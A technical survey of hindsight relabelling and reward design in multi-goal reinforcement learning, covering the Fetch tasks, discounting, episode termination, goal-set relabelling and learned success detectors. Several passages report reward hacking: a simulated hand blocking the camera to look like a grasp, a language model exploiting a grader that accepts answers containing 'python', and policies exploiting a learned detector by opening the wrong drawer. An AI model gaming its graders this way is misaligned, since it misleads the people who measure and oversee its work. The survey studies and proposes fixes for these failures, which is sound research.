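# Hindsight relabelling and replay selection in multi-goal reinforcement learning with sparse or no rewards

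## Learning to reach many goals when reward is rare

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by trial and error in an environment that responds to its actions, a definition close to the one in Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's (1996) survey of the field. In the multi-goal version, one agent must learn to reach many goals, and it finds out which goal applies only when an attempt begins. Often the agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal. Early in training it almost never does, so it accumulates failures that the reward does not distinguish. Hindsight relabelling learns from those failures by treating a state the agent did reach as though it had been the goal. Replay selection means choosing which stored attempts to train on, and how often.

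### A robot arm and a block

In the example used here, a robot arm has to move a block on a table to a target position, which it receives at the start of each attempt, or episode. The settings come from the simulated tasks that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* for a commercial arm called Fetch.

The task is a Markov decision process, defined by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. The state s holds the positions and velocities of the gripper and the block. The action a is four numbers, three that move the gripper and one that opens or closes its fingers. The arm takes 25 actions a second for 50 steps, so an episode lasts two seconds. The reward is 0 on any step where the block lies within 5 cm of the target and −1 on every other step.

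A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action from the current state. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount γ slightly below 1:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Most of the methods in this literature get there through a critic, Q(s, a), which is a learned estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the true values satisfy the Bellman equation,

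Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. Training adjusts the critic until the two sides roughly agree on recorded steps. When the actions form a short list, the agent can simply take the one with the highest value, as in the deep Q-network (DQN). The arm's actions are continuous, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions that the critic scores highly. Deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG) is the standard early method of that type.

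The recorded steps, or transitions, are stored in a replay buffer, from which training draws random batches. Older versions of the policy collected most of these transitions. Learning about one policy from data collected by another is called off-policy learning. DQN and DDPG can both do this, and hindsight relabelling in its usual form depends on it.

### Goals as inputs

The target needs a place in this notation. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, attach to every goal g in a goal space G a success predicate, a test that a state either passes or fails. They also assume a mapping from states to goals, here written φ, such that every state passes the test for the goal φ(s). In the block task G is three-dimensional space, φ(s) is the position of the block, and the predicate is

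‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε,

with the tolerance ε equal to 5 cm. The mapping throws away the gripper's pose and all the velocities. How much it should throw away is a real choice. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that if a cube-placement goal covers the whole state, the robot must also reproduce the arm configuration, gripper state and velocities of the reference state, none of which matter to where the cube sits.

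The target given at the start is the commanded goal, and φ(s) is the achieved goal. The environment draws the commanded goal together with the starting state and holds it fixed for the episode. The policy becomes a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), and the critic becomes Q(s, a, g). In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) treat the pair (s, g) as the state of a larger, ordinary decision process in which g never changes, so standard Q-learning applies without modification.

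Learning about many goals from a single step is an old idea. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG-learning, and a companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, spells out how it works. The algorithm has no reward function. It keeps a table DG(s, a, g) of the expected number of steps from s to g when the first action is a, with the entry equal to 0 once s = g. After each real step from s to s′ it makes the update

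DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α (1 + min_{a′} DG(s′, a′, g)),

where α is a learning rate. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on whether g was the goal the agent was pursuing. In Kaelbling's words the goal matters "only for bookkeeping purposes", and so the algorithm can run the same update for every g in the table. The extra updates do nothing for the goal at hand. They pay off when the goal changes: with changing goals, DG-learning needed about a tenth of the data that conventional Q-learning did. The price is a table whose size grows with the square of the number of states, and work per step that grows with the number of states, neither of which is any use for a block that can lie anywhere on a table.

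*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a function, such as a neural network, that takes both the state and the goal as input. An earlier system, Horde, had learned a separate value function for each goal. In the new design, what the network learns about one goal carries over to similar goals, as it already did for similar states. In a small grid world, Schaul and colleagues trained on half of the possible goals and obtained useful behaviour on the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained only on goals in three rooms, and the network still produced workable directions to goals in the fourth. These results are encouraging for generalisation, but in both experiments the network learned from the true values, which is easier than having to discover them by acting. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via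 Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still describes the design as a standard formulation.

### Why rare reward stalls learning

Before the arm has learned anything, it receives a reward of −1 at every step. A critic can fit this experience perfectly by predicting a single value, −1/(1 − γ), which is the discounted sum of endless −1 rewards. When γ is 0.98, this value is −50, and it satisfies the Bellman equation because −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50. The training error is then zero, but the value is the same for every state, action and goal, so the critic gives the actor no basis for choosing one movement over another. OpenAI made the same point when it announced the Fetch tasks, saying that a constant reward contains no learning signal. *GCHR* (2025) starts from the same problem.

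The agent can't tell better behaviour from worse until it succeeds, so a lot depends on how long it must wait for a success. According to Blier and Ollivier, with noise in n dimensions, the probability of landing within ε of a goal g fixed in advance shrinks like εⁿ. If chance spreads the achieved goal over an n-dimensional region without favouring any single point, this probability is roughly the density near g times the volume of a ball of radius ε, and that volume is proportional to εⁿ.

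Suppose, for illustration, that the block is equally likely to end up anywhere in a region 50 cm across, the tolerance is 5 cm, and the target is well inside the region. On the flat table top, with n = 2, about one episode in 32 ends in success. If the target can also be in the air, so that n = 3, about one in 240 does. For a goal with six dimensions and the same ratio of tolerance to range, the rate is about one in 190,000, and halving the tolerance makes success 64 times rarer. These figures are optimistic for an untrained arm, which may go through a whole episode without touching the block.

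In a noisy continuous environment, even the best policy cannot hit a point exactly, so with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the true values also shrink towards zero as ε does. In a deterministic environment, the best policy may hit the goal exactly, so its value need not shrink, but the learner still finds the reward at a rate of only about εⁿ because its exploratory actions are random. Blier and Ollivier call this problem vanishing rewards. In their toy experiment, ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning no longer learned at n = 6.

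Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small puzzle to show why better exploration may not be enough when reward is rare. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a random target. Every target is at most n flips away, but there are 2ⁿ strings, and DQN alone solved the puzzle only up to n = 13 (8,192 strings). Beyond n = 40 (about a trillion strings), they expect standard methods never to see a reward other than −1. They argue that exploration bonuses would not help, because the agent already visits varied states and there are too many to cover. The robot results fit this argument, since DDPG without relabelling failed to solve pushing, sliding or pick-and-place with the Fetch arm.

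### Changing the goal after the episode

A failed episode still holds information, because the block may well have moved. The commanded goal g affects the episode only through the policy's choice of actions. Given those actions, the block's motion depends on physical properties such as its mass and the friction of the table, so the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) do not depend on g. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) therefore replaces g in a stored transition with another goal g′ and recomputes the reward from the success predicate. The environment could equally well have produced the relabelled transition under g′. For example, if the target was on the left and the block slid 20 cm to the right, using the block's final position as the goal changes the last step's reward from −1 to 0.

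Hindsight relabelling requires that the goal not affect how the environment behaves. If a physical peg marked the target and the block could bump into it, changing the goal in the recorded data would not move the peg. The training program must also be able to compute the reward for a goal the agent was not given. Plappert and colleagues therefore made their environments report the desired and achieved goals separately at each step, and exposed the reward function so that training programs can call it with any goal.

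Relabelling a trajectory also makes it off-policy, as Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) note in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, because a policy aiming at g′ would generally have acted differently. Plappert and colleagues consider relabelled data unusually off-policy. Ordinary replay data come from a slightly older version of the same policy, whereas relabelling gives the network a different goal.

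The argument holds when g′ is chosen without looking at s′. Hindsight chooses g′ based on what happened next, so when outcomes are partly random, it can overestimate the value of the action that led to them. Blier and Ollivier proved that this bias disappears in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable.

The swap can use any number of replacement goals, and Kaelbling's table used every goal. According to Matthews and colleagues, most modern methods use only one or a few because the computation needed in a straightforward implementation grows in proportion to the number of goals.

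### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Many papers in this area describe their setting as having no rewards, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the first case, the data contain no rewards, but a success predicate exists. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines offline goal-conditioned learning, which is learning from a fixed log with no further interaction, as a decision process without rewards plus a set of unlabelled trajectories. Its objective still counts discounted visits to the goal, and each test task has its own success criterion. Vélez García and colleagues also start from reward-free logs, then use a predicate with an explicit tolerance to mark each relabelled transition as a success or a failure. The training program computes the reward whenever the learning rule needs it.

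In the second meaning, training never computes a reward. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a critic as a classifier. Given a state and an action, it learns to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states drawn at random from the data. They prove that the ideal classifier ranks actions as a Q-function would for a reward proportional to the probability density of reaching the goal on the next step. This reward is used only in the proof. Goal-conditioned supervised learning also trains without a reward. As *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes it, the method drops reward maximisation and imitates the recorded actions under the relabelled goals.

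The third meaning appears mainly in theoretical work. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent explores before it receives any reward functions.

This difference matters when comparing methods, because one that is reward-free in the first sense still depends on the ε and distance measure its designers chose, while the contrastive critic uses neither during training. Reporting a success rate still requires deciding what counts as success.

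### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence in later sections comes from four sets of simulated tasks. In the Fetch tasks, a robot arm reaches for a point, pushes a block, hits a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, or picks up a block and moves it to a target on the table or in the air. In the Shadow Hand tasks, from the same 2018 release, a human-like hand with 24 joints moves its fingertips to set positions or turns a block, an egg or a pen to a target pose. Both sets are still used, for instance in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025). OGBench offers 85 logged datasets over eight types of environment, from mazes to manipulation and drawing, and scores each trained policy on five start-and-goal pairs per task.

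*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) presents JaxGCRL, a set of eight environments that run on a graphics processor, including three mazes for a four-legged "ant". It runs ten million steps in about ten minutes. The contrastive method tested there trains without any reward, while the methods compared with it receive a reward of 1 within a set distance of the goal and 0 elsewhere. One of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps no replay buffer and did poorly on every task. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the sparse reward is the likely cause.

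## Writing the goal and the reward, and what each choice makes the agent optimise

Fetch penalises the agent for every step off target, while JaxGCRL rewards it for steps near the goal. The two rewards define the same task in one setting, but whether they match depends on what ends an episode.

### Arrival time and the discount

Let T be the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, with T infinite if it never does. Suppose that arrival ends the episode and that every step up to then costs 1. The return is

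−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

T varies from one attempt to the next, so a policy's value is the average of this, −(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ). Since γ is fixed, only E[γ^T] differs between policies. A single reward of 1 on arrival, discounted over T steps, has an expected value of E[γ^T], so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Some programs don't penalise the arriving step, which replaces T with T − 1 but doesn't change the order. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing exploration goals, uses the reward on arrival, so a goal that no policy can reach has a value of 0 instead of the −1/(1 − γ) derived earlier for step penalties.

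E[γ^T] depends on both the chance of reaching the goal and the time taken, and γ determines how much speed matters relative to reliability. Suppose the arm can reliably carry the block to the target in 20 steps, or bat it there in 5 steps with a 20% chance of knocking it off the table for good. Carrying has value γ²⁰ and batting has value 0.8γ⁵. These are equal when γ¹⁵ = 0.8, so the agent should bat the block if γ is below about 0.985 and carry it if γ is higher.

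| Objective | Carry (20 steps, certain) | Bat (5 steps, 80%) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[γ^T] with γ = 0.98 | 0.668 | 0.723 | bat |
| E[γ^T] with γ = 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.761 | carry |
| −E[T], no discount | −20 | −∞ | carry |
| −E[T], with T capped at 50 | −20 | −14 | bat |

At γ = 0.98, saving 15 steps justifies up to a 26% chance of permanent failure. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 14%. People often choose γ to keep learning stable and may not notice that it also determines how much risk the agent should accept. Taking this risk is correct under the objective, whereas relabelling can cause an error in the critic by making it overvalue lucky actions.

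Discounting can be read as assuming that an outside event stops the agent with probability 1 − γ at every step, so that γ^T is the probability of getting through T steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this reading, which also helps explain why discounting makes gambles attractive. With γ at 0.98, the "certain" 20-step route is valued as if it carried a one-in-three risk of interruption, even though nothing actually interrupts the arm 2% of the time. A much shorter route with a 20% risk can therefore look better.

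Raising γ makes the agent less willing to risk permanent failure, but the agent still prefers variable arrival times to a fixed time with the same average, because γ^T is a convex function of T. At γ = 0.98, an even chance of arriving in 5 or 35 steps is worth 0.699, against 0.668 for always arriving in 20. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.827 and 0.818.

It also follows that the critic's value does not give the success rate. Yang and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the goal within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1), where V is the value. For the batted block, whose value at γ = 0.98 is 0.723, this guarantees only a 36% or 37% chance of reaching the goal within 50 steps, while the true chance is 80%.

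Without discounting, a reward of −1 per step makes the agent minimise its expected arrival time. This expectation is infinite if there is any chance, however small, that the agent gets permanently stuck. The agent would therefore take any number of extra steps to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of getting stuck. If every route carries some such risk, all routes score −∞ and the objective cannot rank them.

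Capping the cost solves this. Vélez García and colleagues include in their experiments an undiscounted learner that clamps its value estimates at the cost of a maximum number of steps, so getting stuck has about the same cost as using all of those steps. The cap then takes over the role of γ. In the example, batting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × H for a cap of H steps, which is lower than the cost of carrying whenever H is below 80. With a cap of 50 steps, the length of an episode in the Fetch tasks, the agent again chooses to bat.

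### Arriving and staying

In the derivation above, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, but Fetch episodes always run for 50 steps. Their return is minus the discounted number of steps spent away from the goal, so the agent maximises it by spending as much time at the goal as it can.

Ending the episode when the agent first reaches the goal often ranks policies the same way as continuing with a reward of 1 per step at the goal. If the agent can always stay once it has arrived, as with a block at rest on a rough table, and episodes are long, the continuing reward is worth E[γ^T]/(1 − γ), where T is the arrival step. This is the value of ending on arrival, E[γ^T], multiplied by a constant. The rankings can differ when arriving fast makes staying hard. Suppose a puck struck hard crosses the target at step 5 and keeps going, while a gentler shot arrives at step 20 and stops. At γ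 = 0.98, if the first touch ends the episode, the hard shot is worth 0.904 and the gentle one 0.668. If the episode continues indefinitely, the hard shot is still worth 0.904, but the gentle one is worth 33.4.

An agent trained only to reach its goal can have a perfect success rate, even if it can't stay there, when success means reaching the goal once. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid that reached its target in every episode but lunged at it and fell over on arrival. The way success is scored therefore matters as much as the reward. In the original HER experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues checked the object's position at the end of the episode, whereas Vélez García and colleagues, in a test described below, count an episode as a success if any state in it meets the goal. A puck that slides across the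 target and off the other side would count as a success only under the second rule.

### When failure ends the episode

Simulators often end the episode when a robot falls or crashes. If the reward is −1 per step, an agent can then score better by falling than by reaching the goal. Without discounting, an agent that falls at step 5 scores −5, one that reaches the goal at step 20 scores −20, and one that tries for 50 steps without success scores −50. The best policy is therefore to fall immediately. Discounting does not fix this, since at γ = 0.98 the fall at step 5 scores −4.8 and the 50-step attempt scores −31.8.

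A reward of 1 on arrival does not have this defect, because an agent that falls gets 0, the same as one that never arrives. The two rewards are equivalent only if failing is as bad as never arriving. The designer can restore the equivalence by giving a reward of −1/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. The discounted return is then −1/(1 − γ) no matter when the agent falls, the same as if it kept trying forever.

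*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this problem with an inverted pendulum. The optimiser minimises costs, and the episode ends if the pendulum leaves the allowed region. This creates a local optimum in which the optimiser drives the pendulum out of the region to stop accumulating cost. The paper suggests a penalty on termination or an "alive bonus" for every step before it. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, uses early termination to discourage falling, since a character that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode. Ending the episode there also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

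The two cases differ in the sign of the reward. Adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts L steps. If all episodes are the same length, this adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking. If the agent can end an episode, a positive c encourages it to continue, while a negative c encourages it to stop. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to walk from human motion data, includes a constant positive "survival" reward to encourage the agent to continue.

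The bonus is safer for tasks with no natural end, such as following a commanded motion. If reaching the goal ends the episode and the bonus is larger than the penalty for each step, the agent earns more reward by never reaching the goal.

Bugs can also introduce this bias. Many implementations of imitation learning wrongly fix the value of terminal states at zero, according to *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks. Two of its tasks use the same small environment, where the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or step into a state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending the episode does badly on the first and well on the second. Running both tasks therefore exposes the bias, which a single benchmark can hide if the bias happens to favour the right behaviour.

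Rewarding time at the goal should protect against falls, since a robot that falls loses all its later time there. However, *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that contrastive learning, the reward-free method described earlier, loses this protection because it gives every trajectory the same total weight, however early it ended. A trajectory that fails L steps after an action should have a weight of only 1 − γ^L. With the paper's γ of 0.99, that is 0.05 for a fall after 5 steps and 0.99 for one after 500. Equal weighting therefore overrates trajectories that fail early, and the agents in the paper's tests reached goals and then crashed into obstacles or fell.

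Li and colleagues put the weight 1 − γ^L back into the critic's training and add to the actor's score the logarithm of a learned estimate of how much of the future the agent will survive. The only extra information this requires is whether an episode ended in failure. When the time limit ends an episode, they count the agent as having survived, because otherwise the estimate would treat running out of time as a failure. Across twelve tasks, their agents spent at least as much time at the goal as the uncorrected agents, and much more in nine.

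### Goals as states, coordinates or sets

The arrival time T also depends on which states count as arrival. In one of Andrychowicz and colleagues' examples, the goal for a point in the plane specifies only its x coordinate, so any y will do. Much offline work has since returned to using the full state as the goal, because that requires no knowledge of the task. But a full-state goal can include conditions that are irrelevant to the task, so the agent may learn that the goal is far away even when the task is finished.

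Vélez García and colleagues show this with their step-counting learner. In a recorded episode where a robot successfully places a cube, the estimated distance to a full-state goal stays near its maximum even as the cube reaches its target, while the estimate based on the cube's position falls steadily.

Their remedy, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabelling (GS-HER, June 2026), starts from the observation that a state proves the reachability of every set of states that contains it. If a trajectory passes through a state where the cube is at some position and the gripper is open, it has shown how to get the cube there, how to open the gripper, and how to do both. GS-HER expresses such sets with a query q, a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the D state coordinates matter. A state s′ satisfies the goal g under the query when

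(1/|q|) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε_q,

where |q| is the number of marked coordinates and ε_q is a tolerance that may depend on the query.

For each training example, the program picks a reference state in the usual way, draws a random query, and labels the example a success or failure by this test. It hides the unmarked coordinates from the part of the network that compares the state with the goal, and gives the network the query. The policy still receives the full current state, and the underlying learning algorithm does not change. In the default version, each random query marks all the coordinates, a scattered subset, or a contiguous block, so the user doesn't have to specify what any coordinate means. At test time, the user chooses the query.

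Vélez García and colleagues tested GS-HER on OGBench with five offline learners and five manipulation tasks, comparing it with full-state goals and with goals restricted in advance to the coordinates used in the benchmark's own success test. Averaged over the 25 combinations, success was 24.5% with full-state goals, 55.0% with GS-HER and 60.6% with the official coordinates. In PointMaze, where the state and the task already match, the corresponding rates were nearly equal, at 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%. This supports the explanation that GS-HER helps by removing irrelevant coordinates, since PointMaze has none.

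The overall average hides a good deal of variation between learners. Averaging their published results for each learner over the five manipulation tasks gives:

| Learner | Full state | GS-HER | Official coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance learning (undiscounted) | 24.4 | 70.6 | 54.8 |
| Implicit value learning | 43.8 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 32.4 | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| Contrastive learning | 11.2 | 34.0 | 46.6 |
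| Imitation | 10.8 | 38.8 | 45.2 |

GS-HER beats the official coordinates only with the distance learner, which Vélez García and colleagues built as a diagnostic tool. On average, GS-HER trails the official coordinates by about 6 points, or about 11 when that learner is excluded, so knowing the right coordinates in advance helps more than the headline average suggests. GS-HER is still a large improvement on full-state goals for every learner.

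GS-HER did worse on AntMaze, where it lowered success from 82% to 54% with implicit value learning and from 61% to 30% with implicit Q-learning. It should have helped, because many of the four-legged robot's joint angles and velocities are irrelevant to where it stands. Using the official coordinates gave 91% and 65%, so ignoring the joints did not cause the drop. Perhaps a network trained on many random queries learns each of them less well. Vélez García and colleagues warn that mixed queries may interfere with one another.

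GS-HER trains a policy whose goal can change after training. The evaluation gave one trained model seven kinds of goal on a single-cube task, counting a position as correct within 4 cm in most cases and a rotation within 20°. The model placed the gripper correctly in 98% of episodes, against 78% for a full-state model, and moved the cube to positions in the air in 99%, against 65%. But it also accepts goals it has not learned to reach reliably. When the goal combined the cube's position and rotation, it succeeded in only 29% of episodes, against 52% for the full-state model.

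### Tolerances and side effects

A larger tolerance ε makes early successes more common, as the εⁿ estimate in the previous section implies, but it also changes what the agent optimises. The predicate is true everywhere within ε of the goal, so an agent rewarded for early arrival has a reason to stop at the nearest edge. If the block starts 20 cm from the target and ε is 5 cm, the quickest success pushes it only 15 cm. Rewarding time at the goal doesn't give the agent a reason to centre the block either, unless noise could knock it back out. Someone who needs the block within 1 cm should not expect that from training with a 5 cm tolerance.

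If the predicate runs only once per step, a tight tolerance can miss a fast-moving object. At the Fetch arm's 25 steps a second, a puck travelling faster than 2.5 metres a second can cross a 10 cm target zone between two checks. Averaging errors across a goal's coordinates can also mask a large error in one of them. With the GS-HER formula and a fixed tolerance, a single wrong coordinate among 28 can be three times as far off as a single wrong one among 3 and still pass. In their test of goal types, Vélez García and colleagues avoid this by checking position and rotation separately and requiring both to pass.

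The agent may change any coordinate left out of the goal without penalty. If a cup stands between the block and its target, pushing straight through it may save a few steps and so raise E[γ^T]. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists side effects among the concrete safety problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. A designer can add the cup's position to the goal, but a test of the final state can't detect a cup that fell and rolled back. A full-state goal covers every object but has the drawback already described.

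Side effects are awkward to handle in a reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a set whose upper drawer was already slightly open. When they rewarded it using the simulator's exact record of how far the middle drawer had moved, success rose by 13.9 percentage points. The share of attempts that also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 2 cm rose by 5.0 points, a change only just distinguishable from zero. In a separate test with a learned reward, they gave no credit whenever an object not named in the instruction had moved. This did not work, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers and so lost their reward too.

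### Rewarding progress

Since a sparse reward gives so little guidance, the obvious alternative is to reward the agent for getting closer. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried this on pushing, sliding and pick-and-place. In place of the sparse reward they used

r = λ|g − x|^p − |g − x′|^p,

where x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ = 0 the agent pays for its distance at every step, and with λ = 1 it earns the reduction in distance. No version solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight relabelling. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not help either. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

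The four versions of the reward differ less than they seem to. Let d_t be the distance after t steps, raised to the power p, and let D = d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … With λ = 0 the return is −D. With λ = 1 the terms partly cancel, and the return is d₀ − (1 − γ)D. The starting distance d₀ is the same for every policy, so in a task without an end both returns rank policies by D alone. D also doesn't determine success. A policy that leaves the box 6 cm from the target scores almost as well as one that leaves it 5 cm away, but with a 5 cm tolerance only the second succeeds. Andrychowicz and colleagues name this mismatch as one likely reason these rewards failed.

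Their other explanation is that the reward penalises clumsy attempts, and geometry supports this. Distance is a convex function of position, so random pushes increase the box's average distance from the target even if they cancel out on average. Until the agent can control the box, leaving it alone is the better policy. A sparse reward avoids this problem because it penalises a bad push no more than no push.

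HER could, however, learn from a dense reward on the Fetch and Shadow Hand tasks that OpenAI released the following year, though it did worse than with a sparse one in most environments. Straight-line distance is also the wrong measure in many tasks. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* gives the example of a robot that senses its surroundings with LiDAR, a laser range scanner, where the distance between two readings is a poor guide to progress.

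A way to reward progress without changing the best policy was already known. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is possible if the designer adds to the original reward, rather than replacing it, a term of the form

F(s, s′, g) = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

The potential Φ can be any bounded function that estimates how promising a state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. In the discounted sum over an episode, each step's +γΦ cancels the next step's −Φ, leaving −Φ(s₀, g). This depends only on the start and the goal, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

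Suppose the block is 20 cm from the target, Φ is minus the distance in centimetres, and γ is 0.98. If the agent never touches the block, it receives a shaping reward of 0.98 × (−20) + 20 = 0.4 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.4/0.02 = 20 over an endless episode. If it pushes the block exactly onto the target in one step, it receives 20 immediately and nothing afterwards. The totals are equal, so only the original reward separates the two policies.

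The HER experiment doesn't test potential-based shaping. Its shaped rewards replaced the sparse reward, and even the version that rewarded improvement lacked the discount factor γ. The experiment is still good evidence against using raw distance as the objective.

An agent can't gain reward from the potential term by returning to where it started. Shaped rewards without this property can encourage the agent to loiter. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trained an inspection robot with a reward that included a positive term for facing its target. The robot often collected that reward by rotating in place until time ran out, even though a timeout carried a penalty of 10 and success would have earned 10.

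The guarantee requires Φ to be zero wherever an episode truly ends, whether the agent reached the goal or fell, because otherwise the sum leaves a final term that depends on how the episode ended. The goal must also stay fixed within the sum, so relabelling a transition means recomputing Φ with the new goal. The proof applies only to exact values. Early in training, the critic has not yet learned the later rewards that cancel the immediate ones, so a bad potential can still misdirect exploration for a while. Choosing a good Φ also takes much of the domain knowledge that sparse rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

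### Learned success detectors

Everything so far assumes that a program can measure where the block is. A real robot may have only a camera, in which case a person or a trained model has to evaluate the success predicate from images. In a 2017 experiment retold in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people watched a simulated robot hand from a single angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

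When a detector determines success, T becomes the time until the detector first reports success, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. Even a small error rate can matter a great deal because the detector may run at every step. If it had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it would give at least one in about 40% of 50-step episodes without a real success. Random false alarms mainly add noise, but an agent can learn to cause systematic ones.

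Whether a model exploits a flaw in its grader depends on whether it can find what triggers the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders for language models, describes graders that wrongly accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", training reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

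Detectors for robots have improved quickly, but they still make systematic errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt that left a drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When *Robometer* (2026) used the RoboReward project's own model to reward a robot during learning, that model tended to give high scores when the robot was performing the wrong task, and it produced 45 false positives and 6 true ones. Robometer's own model produced 18 true positives and no false ones.

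A few months later, Luo and colleagues showed that a policy could exploit Robometer too. They used the drawer task described above, starting from a policy that opened the correct middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's estimate of success raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's exact measure raised correct openings by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

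Robometer's training recipe ends an episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In recordings of the drawer task, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. If both drawers took equally long to open, an agent maximising E[γ^T], where T is the time when the estimate first passes 0.6, would prefer the wrong drawer.

The effect carried over from simulation to a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the exact measure. Training on Robometer also raised the success rate, from 10.8% to 17.5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives sound advice to log the real task metric separately from the training reward, but logging the success rate here would not have revealed the problem without also counting wrong-drawer failures.

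An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that made no progress and were easy to score low. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. If training rewards a policy but penalises it for drifting from its starting behaviour, an outcome at first becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of the outcomes it competes with. Before training, successes scored 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures grew. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if the detector scores them below successes, as long as it scores them above opening no drawer.

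The rule needs only the untrained policy's attempts, so it can be used as a check before training starts. In a cube-stacking task with a decoy, it correctly identified the one arrangement of three where training would make the results worse, with stacks of the wrong cube rising from 20% to 69%. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, including seven where the prediction was made in advance, but these studies covered only two tasks.

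The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. On the drawer task, this raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as the exact measure. The method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, and a robot learning only in the real world has no equivalent.

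Hindsight relabelling gives a success detector more chances to be wrong, because the detector has to check the relabelled goals as well as the original one. When goals are measured coordinates, a state s passes the test for its own achieved goal φ(s) by definition, but a camera-based detector does not guarantee this. Training then treats each of the detector's false positives as a success.

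## Relabelling stored episodes with goals that were reached

Relabelling is simplest when a program can measure exactly what the agent achieved, as in the Fetch simulator. HER then changes only the data that the learning algorithm trains on.

### The algorithm

```
repeat:
    draw a start state and a commanded goal g
    run the policy for one episode with g as its goal
    store every transition (s, a, s′, g) in the replay buffer
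    repeat several times:
        draw a batch of transitions from the buffer
        for each transition, with probability k/(k + 1):
            replace g with a goal achieved in the same episode
        compute each reward from φ(s′) and the transition's goal
        update the critic and the policy on the batch
```

Here, k is the number of relabelled transitions the learner trains on for each one that keeps its commanded goal. Any off-policy learner can carry out the update in the last line.

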